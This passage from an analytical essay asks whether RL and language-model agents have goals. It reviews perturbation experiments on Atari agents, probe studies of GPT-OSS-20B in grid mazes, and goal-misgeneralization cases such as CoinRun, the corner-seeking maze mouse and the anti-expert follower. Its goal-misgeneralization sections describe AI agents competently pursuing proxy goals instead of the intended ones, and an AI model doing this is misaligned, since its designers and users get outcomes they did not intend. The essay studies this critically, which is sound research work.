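To correct the agent's visual input, they trained a second network to translate each altered frame into a frame of the original game. They trained it on two separate collections of screenshots from an untrained player, one from each version of the game, with no matching pairs of frames. The translator had to produce images that another network could not distinguish from real Breakout frames, and translating an image into the other version and back had to reproduce the original image. The agent received no further training. If $\pi(a\mid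 s)$ is the agent's probability of taking action $a$ given the ordinary frame $s$, and $G$ is the translator, then the agent with the translator acts on an altered frame $t$ according to $\pi(a\mid G(t))$.

| Change to the picture | Score without translation | Score with translation |
|---|---|---|
| A brick-sized rectangle in the background | 3 | 362 |
| A square that moves between three places | 0 | 300 |
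| Green lines in the background | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines on the left side | 0 | 338 |

On the unaltered game the same agent scored 302.

Each score comes from a single test game, and Gamrian and Goldberg chose among versions of the translator by how well the agent played with them, so the scores in the last column are probably inflated. But this kind of selection is unlikely to explain a rise from 0 to 300. The score rose even though the translations weren't very good. Some bricks were smudged or missing, and the ball disappeared in some frames.

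They also tried the usual remedy of training the old network further on the new version. This worked no better than training a new network from scratch, and sometimes worse. With the rectangle on screen, a new network reliably passed 300 points, while the pre-trained ones struggled to pass 200. The translator shows that the agent had kept everything it needed to score 300, but someone who knew only the retraining results would probably have concluded that it had learned nothing about Breakout worth keeping.

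So the failure was perceptual. The policy network had exactly the same weights when it scored 0 points as when it scored 300. If it had the goal of hitting the ball when it played well, it still had that goal when it scored 0, and it would have been wrong to infer from that score that the goal was missing.

This doesn't show that the agent had the goal. If a supermarket's automatic door stops opening because its sensor is dirty, wiping the sensor will fix it, but nobody would take this as evidence that the door wants to let people in. A policy made only of reflexes, such as "when there is a white dot to the left of the paddle, go left", would likewise recover as soon as the dot was visible again.

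The repair was only partial on a harder game, Road Fighter, a car-racing game with four levels that look different but have the same rules. An agent trained on the first level scored over 10,000 there and 0 on each of the others. Translating images of the later levels into the first raised its scores to 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050. Errors in the translation caused some of the remaining shortfall. For example, the translator had trained only on scenes from the beginning of the game, and it drew cars of every colour as red. Some of those cars are worth 1,000 points when collected, but in red they looked like obstacles, so the agent steered around them. An observer who saw only the real screen would have thought that the agent didn't care about points.

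Other losses on Road Fighter seem to come from a lack of skill. The later levels have winding roads and the first level has none, so the agent had never had to learn to drive on them. After more training, with the repaired agent's games as examples, new agents scored over 10,000 on all three levels. But these agents have new policies, so we can't infer from their success what the old agent was pursuing.

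### Agents that see only objects

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, changed the input from the beginning. Their method, OCCAM (Object-Centric Attention via Masking), finds the objects on an Atari screen and blacks out everything else. In one version the objects keep their appearance, and in another each becomes a plain white box. The policy learns from the masked picture, so this is a comparison between agents that learned the same game from different inputs, and not a repair of a finished policy. (Several of the researchers also worked on the study by Delfosse and colleagues, where masks likewise protected Breakout agents from a red paddle, so the two results aren't independent.)

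All the agents below trained with PPO on 40 million frames of the original game. The scores are averages over the middle half of the test games.

| Game and change | Ordinary greyscale picture | Objects only | White boxes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, all bricks red | 290 → 306 | 324 → 315 | 360 → 347 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball redder | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 |
| Boxing, both boxers recoloured | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 |
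| Riverraid (fly a jet up a river), new colours | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 |
| Riverraid, a straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 |

In Breakout, a change of colour harms performance less when the mask removes more of an object's appearance. Recolouring the red bricks barely affects any of the agents. The recoloured bricks in the imaginary program therefore illustrate a perceptual failure reasonably well, but they don't reliably show which colours a real network depends on.

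The straight river is more surprising, because the masks made things worse by creating a predictive failure while fixing a perceptual one. A mask that keeps only the objects also hides the river banks. Blüml and colleagues found that agents could still do well on the original game without seeing the banks, since an agent can learn where the river goes by playing. But the agent is then flying from memory, so when the river changes, its expectations are wrong and it can't see that they are.

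Masks don't help with Freeway either. The agents' failure to cross may lie deeper than perception, but they may also fail to recognize that the cars have stopped. The stopped cars all stand at the edge of the screen, which probably never happened during training, so even a clean picture of white boxes is unfamiliar.

During training, the game randomly repeated the agent's last action a quarter of the time, but the main tests turned this off. When Blüml and colleagues turned it back on in a variation where the cars keep starting and stopping, the agents with ordinary pictures went from about 12 crossings to over 20, and those with white boxes went from about 11 to 19. The researchers don't discuss the difference. One possible explanation is that a policy with no randomness can repeat the same useless response to the same picture until a forced repetition moves the chicken (the player's character)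 to a position where it can make progress. If that's right, some of the failure came from getting stuck, which can happen to an agent with or without a goal.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer's paddle moves up and down with the ball, so the paddle's height is a good indication of the ball's height. Blüml and colleagues describe a 2024 finding by Quentin Delfosse and others that agents trained on Pong act mainly on the position of the opponent's paddle and largely ignore the path of the ball.

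The test for this uses a "lazy" opponent, which stands still while the ball travels towards the agent and moves again only after the agent has hit the ball back. Each frame still looks like ordinary Pong, but the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball is when the agent needs that information.

A PPO agent that beat the normal opponent 21–0 lost to the lazy one by about four points on average. Agents trained with two other algorithms beat the lazy opponent by 3 and 18 points, so the shortcut isn't inevitable. The agents that did worst received a list of the objects' positions and other properties instead of a picture. They lost to the lazy opponent 21–0 after beating the normal one 21–0, even though their list always included the ball's position.

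The agent wrongly expected the ball to be level with the opponent's paddle. This can't be a perceptual failure like the one in Breakout. Similarly, a driver in fog who stays on the road by following the tail lights of the car ahead will go wrong when that car turns into a driveway. Her eyes are fine, and she wants to stay on the road as much as ever.

Masked agents did better here too. With the opponent hidden, agents with all four kinds of mask scored perfectly, so they could play from the ball alone. With the lazy opponent in view, their average margins ranged from 8 to 20 points, which suggests that most of them still used its paddle to some extent when they could see it. Blüml and colleagues also cite earlier work in which agents trained directly on altered versions of the game did as well as on the original. That work shows only that the altered games are learnable, because training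 on them produces a different policy.

The ordinary Pong agent's failure against the lazy opponent doesn't show whether it has the goal of hitting the ball. The agent might be trying to meet the ball and using the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is. Or it might have a reflex that keeps its paddle at a certain height relative to the other one, without aiming at any outcome. Both would put the agent's paddle in the same wrong place.

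### A language model with a blurred map

All these cases raise the difficulty Bennett described, that we can't work out what an agent wants from its behaviour without knowing what it believes. If we could find out what the agent believes in some other way, we could ask whether its mistakes make sense given those beliefs. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

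Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. It received a text grid showing its position, the walls and a goal square, and a prompt telling it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Its task therefore came from an instruction, whereas the game-playing agents learned theirs through reward. It chose one move at a time and could always see the whole grid. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from completely open to mazes without loops. The share of its moves that were on a shortest route to the goal was 97.3% on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It made no mistakes in open grids, but only 66.6% of its moves in the mazes were right.

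They then transformed the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, transposing them, or swapping the start with the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's success rate or the accuracy of its moves, and the effects were small. A rotated grid would be new to a network that had memorised particular layouts, so this is some evidence that the model's moves depend on where the goal is.

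#### The useless key

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, which it did successfully every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. A further set of grids had two equally short routes, one with a key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

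Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. That would be a motivational explanation, or close to one. But the prompt for these grids also explained at length how keys and doors work, and stressed that the key has to come first. After reading this, the model may fetch a key because it expects to need it, even with no door in sight. The model would make the same detour whether it was drawn to keys or mistaken about what they are for.

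#### Reading the map from the network

To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues recorded its *activations*, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, just before it began to reason about its move. They trained a separate small network, called a *probe*, to predict what was on a square from these activations and the square's coordinates. By applying the probe to every square, they could reconstruct the model's map of the whole grid.

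The maps were blurred. The probe identified around 70% of squares correctly, and a simpler linear probe identified only 39.1% on grids where the first got 75.7%. The first probe usually marked the goal and the agent in the right area but spread each over several squares. Even on the largest grids, its top prediction for either was on average less than two steps from the true position, but it was less accurate for walls.

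They also took readings after the model's reasoning. By then, the accuracy of the map had dropped from 75% to 60%, but a probe for plans predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, up from 41.5%. Before reasoning, the same kind of probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would be right in about 0.1%, but that is easy to beat because routes often continue in a straight line.

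For each move, Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the true grid and on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. They take this to mean that a substantial share of the failures come from an inaccurate picture of the world rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

#### How much the 57.9% shows

That figure is a plain average over the five grid sizes, and other ways of averaging give different results. Averaging over the levels of wall density gives 61.1%. Weighting the densities by how often the model went wrong lowers the figure to about 51%, because the mazes have the most mistakes and the lowest rate, 37.4%. Weighting the grid sizes in the same way raises it to about 63%. Both weighted figures assume that each row of the published table covers the same number of moves. In several rows of the table,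 the percentage of moves that are right on both maps is also higher than the percentage that are right on the decoded map, which is impossible if the columns match their description in the text.

More importantly, Arghal and colleagues don't report how many mistakes would match the decoded map by chance. In a maze without loops, exactly one of the four moves is right on any given map, so a mistake is one of the other three. If the decoded map pointed in a wrong direction every time the model made a mistake, and the mistakes were random, a third of them would match. Since the decoded map often points in the right direction, the rate should be lower, and 37.4% looks better than chance. But the chance rate would be higher for a model that avoids walking into walls, because it has fewer ways to go wrong. In a corridor, its only possible mistake is to turn back, which matches whenever the decoded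 map has the goal behind it. In more open grids, where two moves are often equally good, a random mistake could easily match half the time, so the 88.4% in the second most open grids is less impressive than it looks. A good control would pair each mistake with an equally inaccurate map decoded from a different grid and count the matches.

The model's moves also fit the true grid better than the decoded map. On average, 86.9% were right on the true grid and 82.5% on the decoded one, which would be strange if the model acted on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues describe the gap as consistent, though it is reversed at one density. In the reverse comparison, between about 61% and 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid, depending on grid size. So the true grid explains departures from the decoded map at least as well as the decoded map explains mistakes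 on the true grid.

The most likely reason is that the decoded map contains only part of the information available to the model. The probe reads a few positions in one layer before the reasoning starts, while the model can still use the text of the grid as it reasons and chooses. Arghal and colleagues point to the blurring, because their method has to pick a single square for the agent and another for the goal. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate squares instead, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the true grid did. But with more candidates, more moves count as right for at least one of them, so some of this improvement would occur even if the maps were useless.

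Finally, Arghal and colleagues tried *activation patching*, which means copying activations from one run of a network into another to see if the output changes. They used pairs of 7 × 7 grids in which the agent or the goal was in a different place, which changed the best move. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did, but only at the text of the grid or at the last position before the answer. Copying at the grid text is close to giving the model the other grid, and the last position comes after the model has finished reasoning. So there is no direct evidence that the map the probe found guides the model's moves. The map may be spread over many layers, as Arghal and colleagues suggest, or it may be a by-product.

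Still, they are right to compare moves with what the agent seems to believe, because a score leaves that out. It's plausible that some of the model's mistakes were sensible given its wrong map of the grid, but 57.9% is not a good estimate of how many. Arghal and colleagues had the same difficulty when they hid parts of the grid until the model came near them. The model backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends, and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger OpenAI model, did many of the same things. They left these grids out of the main study because they could not tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

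### Whether a goal has to survive a new format

Someone could accept all this and still think that a real goal should be more robust. On this view, an agent that wants to hit the ball should still want to hit it after it changes colour, and should find out what it looks like now. Sarah Constantin's essay *Why I am not an AI doomer* defends a strong version of this idea. She argues that agency requires reasoning about cause and effect, of the form "I need to do such-and-such, to get to my goal", and that the goal must stay in place when the agent's way of representing the world changes. One of her examples is the chess engine that can't transfer to a new board format.

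One reader replied that this is easy to fix, since anyone can attach a vision network to a chess engine and have it play from pictures of the board. Another objected that the result is two AI systems connected by extra code, and that the chess engine still can't read a picture. A third reply was that specialised networks are more like pieces of a brain than whole brains, so we should be asking about the combination.

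Gamrian and Goldberg's translator is roughly the attachment the first reader had in mind, and it worked. Its success makes it hard to argue that a policy which fails in a new format has lost its goal or never had one. If the chess engine has the goal of checkmate, it has that goal with or without a camera attached. In some cases the engine can't take the new format as input at all. A network of the AlphaZero type trained on a 19 × 19 Go board can't play on a 13 × 13 board because its architecture is built for the larger one, not because it lacks a goal.

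But the second reader has a point, because the Breakout agent did not look for a translator itself. Gamrian and Goldberg noticed that it was failing, collected the screenshots, trained the second network and picked the version that worked best. An agent that did all this for itself would be pursuing its goal much more persistently than one that kept scoring zero until somebody fixed it. Constantin was asking whether machines will soon become agents of a dangerous kind, and for that question it makes sense to require that an agent fix its own failures. But that requirement is too strong as a condition for having any goal at all. A chess player who has only ever used English notation may be unable to follow a game written in Russian until a friend explains the letters, even though she already wants to win.

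A harder kind of change occurs when the concepts that define the goal turn out to be wrong. A chess position means the same in any format, so a perfect translation exists. A medieval physician who wanted to balance his patients' humours, and then learned that humours don't exist, would have no such translation. He might decide that he had wanted his patients to be healthy all along, or he might not know what to want. The tests on Atari games, such as recolouring a paddle, change the format at most. Because the experimenters have frozen the networks, an agent has little chance to work out a new way of reading the screen, whatever it is pursuing.

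## Competent pursuit of the wrong target

Some agents that fail after a change in their environment still act competently, but towards something other than the intended goal. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agents instead pursue a *proxy goal*, an outcome that went together with the intended goal during training. Such cases matter most to the last step of the argument from failure, from "the agent lacks G" to "the agent has no goals".

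### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun, as described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill it on contact. Only the coin earns reward. The level ends when the character gets the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on many of them and can't succeed by memorising a few.

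Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then they tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

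The agents did sometimes pick up the coin, since it was often in their way. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with a baseline of 55.50% for getting it in passing. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that had a memory. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's score hardly changed. Agents may be slightly drawn to the coin, as Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed it a little less often than a policy blind to it would. But the agent was clearly not running through the level to get it.

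Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the training levels. Changing just 2% of levels made agents much less likely to run past the coin at test time, and changing more levels helped further. In the version by Shah and colleagues, scattering the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. These are new networks, but they show that a network of this kind can learn to detect a coin in the middle of a level and go to it.

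In slides for a conference talk, Langosco and colleagues compare this with a different failure in the same game. When they changed the contrast of the picture the agent receives, its abilities no longer carried over. This is a capability failure, like the ones in the recoloured versions of Breakout. The agent collects fewer coins in both cases.

One way to distinguish an agent pursuing the wrong goal from an incompetent one is to score its behaviour against the proxy goal too. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) first checks that its policies do well on levels where the intended goal and the proxy require the same behaviour. Then, on levels where they require different behaviour, it measures how much each policy would have earned if the proxy had been rewarded. Policies that did badly at the intended goal could still pursue the proxy, so incompetence doesn't explain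 their low scores.

### Agents and devices

Whether an agent is "acting competently towards something else" is a matter of judgement, and Langosco and colleagues wanted a formal definition. They based it on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). Dennett had suggested that we can predict a system by its mechanism or by its goals, and *Agents and Devices* turned this idea into a calculation.

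The calculation compares two explanations of a *trajectory* $\tau$, the sequence of moves a system made. The first treats the system as a *device*, which follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs. The second treats it as an *agent*, which chooses moves because they lead to some goal. An observer doesn't know in advance which rule or which goal, so each explanation is a *mixture*, a weighted average over many candidates:

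$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d),\qquad p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

Here $d$ ranges over the possible devices and $R$ over the possible goals. The weight $\eta$ is how plausible a candidate was beforehand, and $p(\tau\mid\cdot)$ is how likely that candidate was to make exactly these moves. If the two explanations start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

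$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They defined a device as something whose moves depend only on what is in the next cell and on its last move. An agent has one of the balloons as its goal and usually takes a best move towards it. Their test classified a triangle that went straight to a balloon as an agent, along with one that took 66 steps to get somewhere it could have reached in 36. It classified a triangle that went round in circles as a device, along with one that turned whenever it met a wall. This is a stricter standard than Rohin Shah's, since he thought even a hard-coded wall-follower was somewhat goal-directed.

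Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as low reward in the new environment combined with $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. They checked the definition on a 20 × 20 grid with four kinds of behaviour. In the two middle columns, a lower number means the explanation predicted the moves better.

| Behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being an agent |
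|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Knows one path and starts somewhere else | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the second row, the agent explanation predicts the moves about eight million ($e^{30-14.1}$) times better than the device explanation. The test classes the policy as an agent even though it misses the goal every time.

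However, Langosco and colleagues scripted all four behaviours, so none of these moves came from a trained network. In the second row, the script takes the shortest path to a fixed square. In the third, it imitates a policy that has memorised one path from one starting point. If it starts elsewhere, it moves at random for up to 50 steps, and if it crosses the memorised path, it follows that path to the end. The table therefore shows that the formula can distinguish purposeful walks from mostly random ones. It includes no measurement of the CoinRun agent, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

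The devices in the table also have very limited input, and none of them takes its current square into account. A lookup table that lists a move for every square on the grid, like the one for tic-tac-toe, could make the same moves as the script in the second row. The test would call it an agent with the same confidence, because the mixture contains no device of that kind. The 0.9999 therefore means that a goal predicts the moves better than simple reflexes do, which is a weaker claim than saying the system contains a goal.

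The probability of 0.0674 is also easy to misread, because the device explanation predicted the failing policy only about as well as guessing would. It scored 69, and guessing at random among four moves 50 times would score $50\ln 4\approx 69.3$. It was favored only because the agent explanation did slightly worse. Orseau and colleagues got almost the same probability, 0.08, for a triangle that moved completely at random.

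A policy that has memorised one path is a very convenient example of a capability failure, because it was never looking for the goal in the first place. It is less clear what the test would make of an agent that has a goal but can't see properly. Suppose the triangle wants a balloon, all four balloons are to its left, and moving left is the best move for reaching any of them. But its sense of left and right is reversed, so it presses right against a wall for 25 moves. A device needs only one rule to do this: "if there is a wall ahead and the last move was right, move right". By the formulas in Orseau and colleagues' experiments, the device mixture gives these moves a probability of

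$$\frac{3!\;25!}{28!}\approx 3\times 10^{-4},$$

and the agent mixture gives them

$$\left(\frac13\right)^{25}\times\frac{1}{26}\approx 5\times 10^{-14}.$$

The test would classify the triangle as a device, with odds of nearly seven billion to one, even though we assumed it was trying to reach a balloon the whole time.

This happens because the experiments compare every candidate agent with the best moves on the real grid, although the paper's general theory allows an agent's model of the world to be imperfect. The triangle could pass as an agent if we added agents with reversed vision to the mixture, but almost any behaviour could pass if we allowed every possible false belief. Without independent evidence about what the agent perceives, the verdict "device" after a perturbation doesn't show that it has no goal.

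### Whether "move right" is a goal

A sceptic could accept everything about CoinRun and still deny that the agent has a goal, since perhaps it just has reflexes to press right and jump over things. The formalism partly supports this objection. The wrong target in the grid experiment is a place that a policy has to turn corners to reach, whereas "right" is only a direction, and a triangle that moved right at every step would be about the simplest device possible.

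Langosco and colleagues also considered whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, and tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. This is good evidence that the wall was not its target. It doesn't help much against the sceptic, though, because a reflex to press right and a goal of getting as far right as possible would both carry the agent through the wall.

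*CoinRun* (2023) shows a trained agent that keeps jumping up and down indefinitely while the coin is to its left. If the agent's goal was to reach the end of the level, and it has already done so, then jumping is as good as any other action, even though it looks like a reflex.

The agent's network has two outputs, an *actor* that chooses the next action and a *critic* that estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the critic's estimates help determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the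 wall, but the actor moved the agent straight past that point.

The actor doesn't use the critic's estimate when it chooses an action, so the actor and critic can learn different things. If the estimate were a represented goal that guided the agent's actions, the agent should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. It did neither, so the estimate isn't such a goal, and we can't use it to find out what the agent is pursuing. The actor could still contain a goal of its own.

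In the agent's favour, it does much more than press right. It has to time its jumps and avoid moving enemies in levels it has never seen. A list of reflexes covering all this would be long, whereas "get as far right as you can without dying" is short and predicts most of what the agent does. Orseau and colleagues say something similar about the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. That network can play well without searching ahead, so it is entirely reactive, but saying that it wants to win is much simpler than describing it mechanically with a huge list of numbers.

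This is probably enough on an account of goals based on prediction, but other accounts require more. The LessWrong post *discovering agents* discusses a causal definition that excludes the thermostat because it can't adapt to a swapped heater. Most reinforcement learning agents would likewise change their policy only if someone retrained them, so this definition counts the training process as the agent.

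CoinRun is therefore weak evidence of a represented goal. A level in which the agent has to go left first to get further right would be more informative. If the agent took the detour, a reflex to press right couldn't explain it.

### Corners, colours and keys

In some of the other experiments by Langosco and colleagues, the agent did have to take detours. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a different maze each time, always with the cheese in the top right corner. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

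The algorithm that generates the mazes makes them without loops, so there is only one direct route to the corner, and it will often go down or to the left. A mouse that could only press up and right would get stuck in the first dead end. A mouse that followed the wall would reach the corner eventually, but it would then keep going and come across the cheese as well. So it's hard to think of a simple reflex that would explain the mouse's behaviour, and this makes the maze a much stronger case than CoinRun. The preference for the corner was also persistent. Langosco and colleagues trained other agents with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner, and these agents continued to use location as a guide until the region was quite large. (Behaviour alone can't show whether the network represents the corner, but researchers have looked for an answer by editing the activations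 of similar maze networks.)

In a second maze experiment, the target was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so no fixed direction or location could be a proxy for it. At test time, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line. Out of 102 runs, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. It seemed to be pursuing yellow objects of any shape.

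*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found a flaw in the test. The program shrank each picture to 64 × 64 pixels before passing it to the network, which made the lines invisible about half the time and the gems about a fifth of the time. In some runs, the agent may have gone to the gem because it could see no other object.

To remove the problem, the researchers drew new objects and used 5 × 5 mazes with no dead ends. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes, measuring each agent's ability separately from its preference. A trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, and a random one took 96. An agent will sometimes step on one object by accident on its way to the other, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

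The first 100 agents differed only in the random seed used to train them. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, while several equally capable agents had no preference. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line.

The likely reason is that the network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either. An agent that relies on the red grid will miss a green line and go to the yellow gem, while one that relies on the green grid can see the green line. In a simpler version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red line and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the red line and the yellow gem. There were also some odd exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white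 line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

So something like "it goes to whatever is bright in the red grid" describes many of the agents better than "the agent prefers colour to shape". Their behaviour is just as directed under this description. But an agent can be heading for something that people have no word for and wouldn't notice, so a human observer might easily conclude that it wasn't heading for anything.

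The last of Langosco and colleagues' experiments uses a maze with keys and chests. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. At test time there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them.

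The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent has already collected, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the displayed keys. It then got neither keys nor chests, so scoring it on the proxy goal would have been as unhelpful as scoring it on the intended one. Yet its movements had an obvious target. If it was pursuing keys, it had the wrong goal and also failed at it, because it mistook the display for keys it could collect.

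### Two changes to one agent

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more broadly, so that it also applies to systems trained without reinforcement learning. They call a model *capable* of a task in a given setting if it would do the task well after a small amount of extra training or prompting, compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without any further tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal instead.

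The capability requirement, an addition to the definition by Langosco and colleagues, excludes agents that do something else because they can no longer do what their designers wanted. But Shah and colleagues say explicitly that the model doesn't need an internal representation of the goal or a desire to pursue it. Even a clear case of goal misgeneralization in their sense therefore doesn't automatically involve a represented goal.

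Their most relevant example is an agent in a simulated 3D world that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It isn't told the order, but an expert bot that visits the spheres correctly is often present during training, and the agent learns to follow it. The agent gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it can observe the rewards it has received.

When Shah and colleagues turned this agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. In another test, they left its view alone and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed the anti-expert around the obstacles, collected penalties repeatedly, and scored far worse than a random policy would have.

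Someone who saw only the upside-down test might have concluded that the agent had no goals. Yet the same agent, with its view the right way up, pursued its partner competently even at a heavy cost in reward. A perturbation that makes an agent helpless can hide a goal that another perturbation brings out. (The sceptic about CoinRun could reply that following is also a reflex, as it is in ducklings. But following a partner through an obstacle course calls for different movements each time, so it would have to be a fairly sophisticated one.)

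Shah and colleagues' other examples vary in how much they support talk of goals. In one, an agent on a 14 × 14 grid collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can also pick up shields. An agent trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around during training. When tested on 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it got fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer episodes. It still collected some apples, so its behaviour was somewhere between pursuing apples and pursuing shields.

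Another example is Gopher, DeepMind's language model. Its prompt contained ten worked sums, each with two unknown quantities that the model had to ask about. When it then got a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. Shah and colleagues describe the wrong goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. It seems just as natural to say that the model was copying the pattern of the examples, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer either description.

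### From the wrong goal to no goal

The last step of the argument from failure relies on the premise that if this agent had any goal, it would be G. On accounts that define goals by behaviour, the mouse that goes to the corner and the agent that follows the anti-expert are counterexamples, because each lacks the intended goal but has a different one.

On representational accounts, these cases aren't established counterexamples, because nobody has shown from these tests that an internal state representing the corner guides the mouse. They still undermine the premise, because in the first maze experiment every reward for reaching the cheese was also a reward for reaching the corner. The mouse's lack of a goal about cheese is therefore very little evidence about whether it has a goal about corners.

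None of this refutes the earlier claim that the agent lacks G. The mouse doesn't have the goal of getting cheese wherever it is, and it would be correct to infer only that from its failure. These cases also don't show that an agent always has some other goal when it misses the intended one. If a CoinRun agent fails when the contrast changes, it may have been pursuing the coin, the end of the level, or nothing. Shah and colleagues point out that researchers designed many of the known examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so they are weak evidence of how common it is.

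### Goals left over from earlier training

If the reward doesn't determine what an agent will pursue in a new situation, the agent's training history might help predict it. Brown and Young (2026) tried to make this prediction in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*.

Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects in 8 × 8 mazes. Each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Some agents trained in a single stage with one target, such as a red cross, and most had a second stage with a different target. Brown and Young then put the agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training.

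If the agents had simply broken down in these new mazes, their choices should have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent, and assumed that the agent chooses object A over object B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

An agent that preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A wouldn't fit this formula. Scores calculated from three quarters of the data correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. So the agents' choices were mostly consistent, though nothing in their training had required this. Consistency doesn't prove that a represented goal lies behind the choices, because a network that was simply drawn to crosses more strongly than to rings would be consistent too.

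Agents often kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. They continued to favour the colour or shape of their first target even when the second target didn't have it. If the two targets shared a feature, agents came to favour it more strongly, and they favoured the second target's new feature less than they otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value and an object's value depends on the sum of its features' values. Training on a target raises the values of its features until the target's value reaches a certain level, then stops. In a simplified version, all feature values start at zero and rise at the same rate, and training stops when the target's value reaches 2.

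1. After training on a red cross, red is worth 1 and cross is worth 1.
2. The second target is a blue cross. It is already worth 1, because of its shape, so it needs only 1 more. Blue rises to 0.5 and cross rises to 1.5.
3. In a maze with a red ring and a blue ring, the red ring is worth 1 and the blue one 0.5. The agent tends to choose red, although its most recent training rewarded it for reaching something blue.

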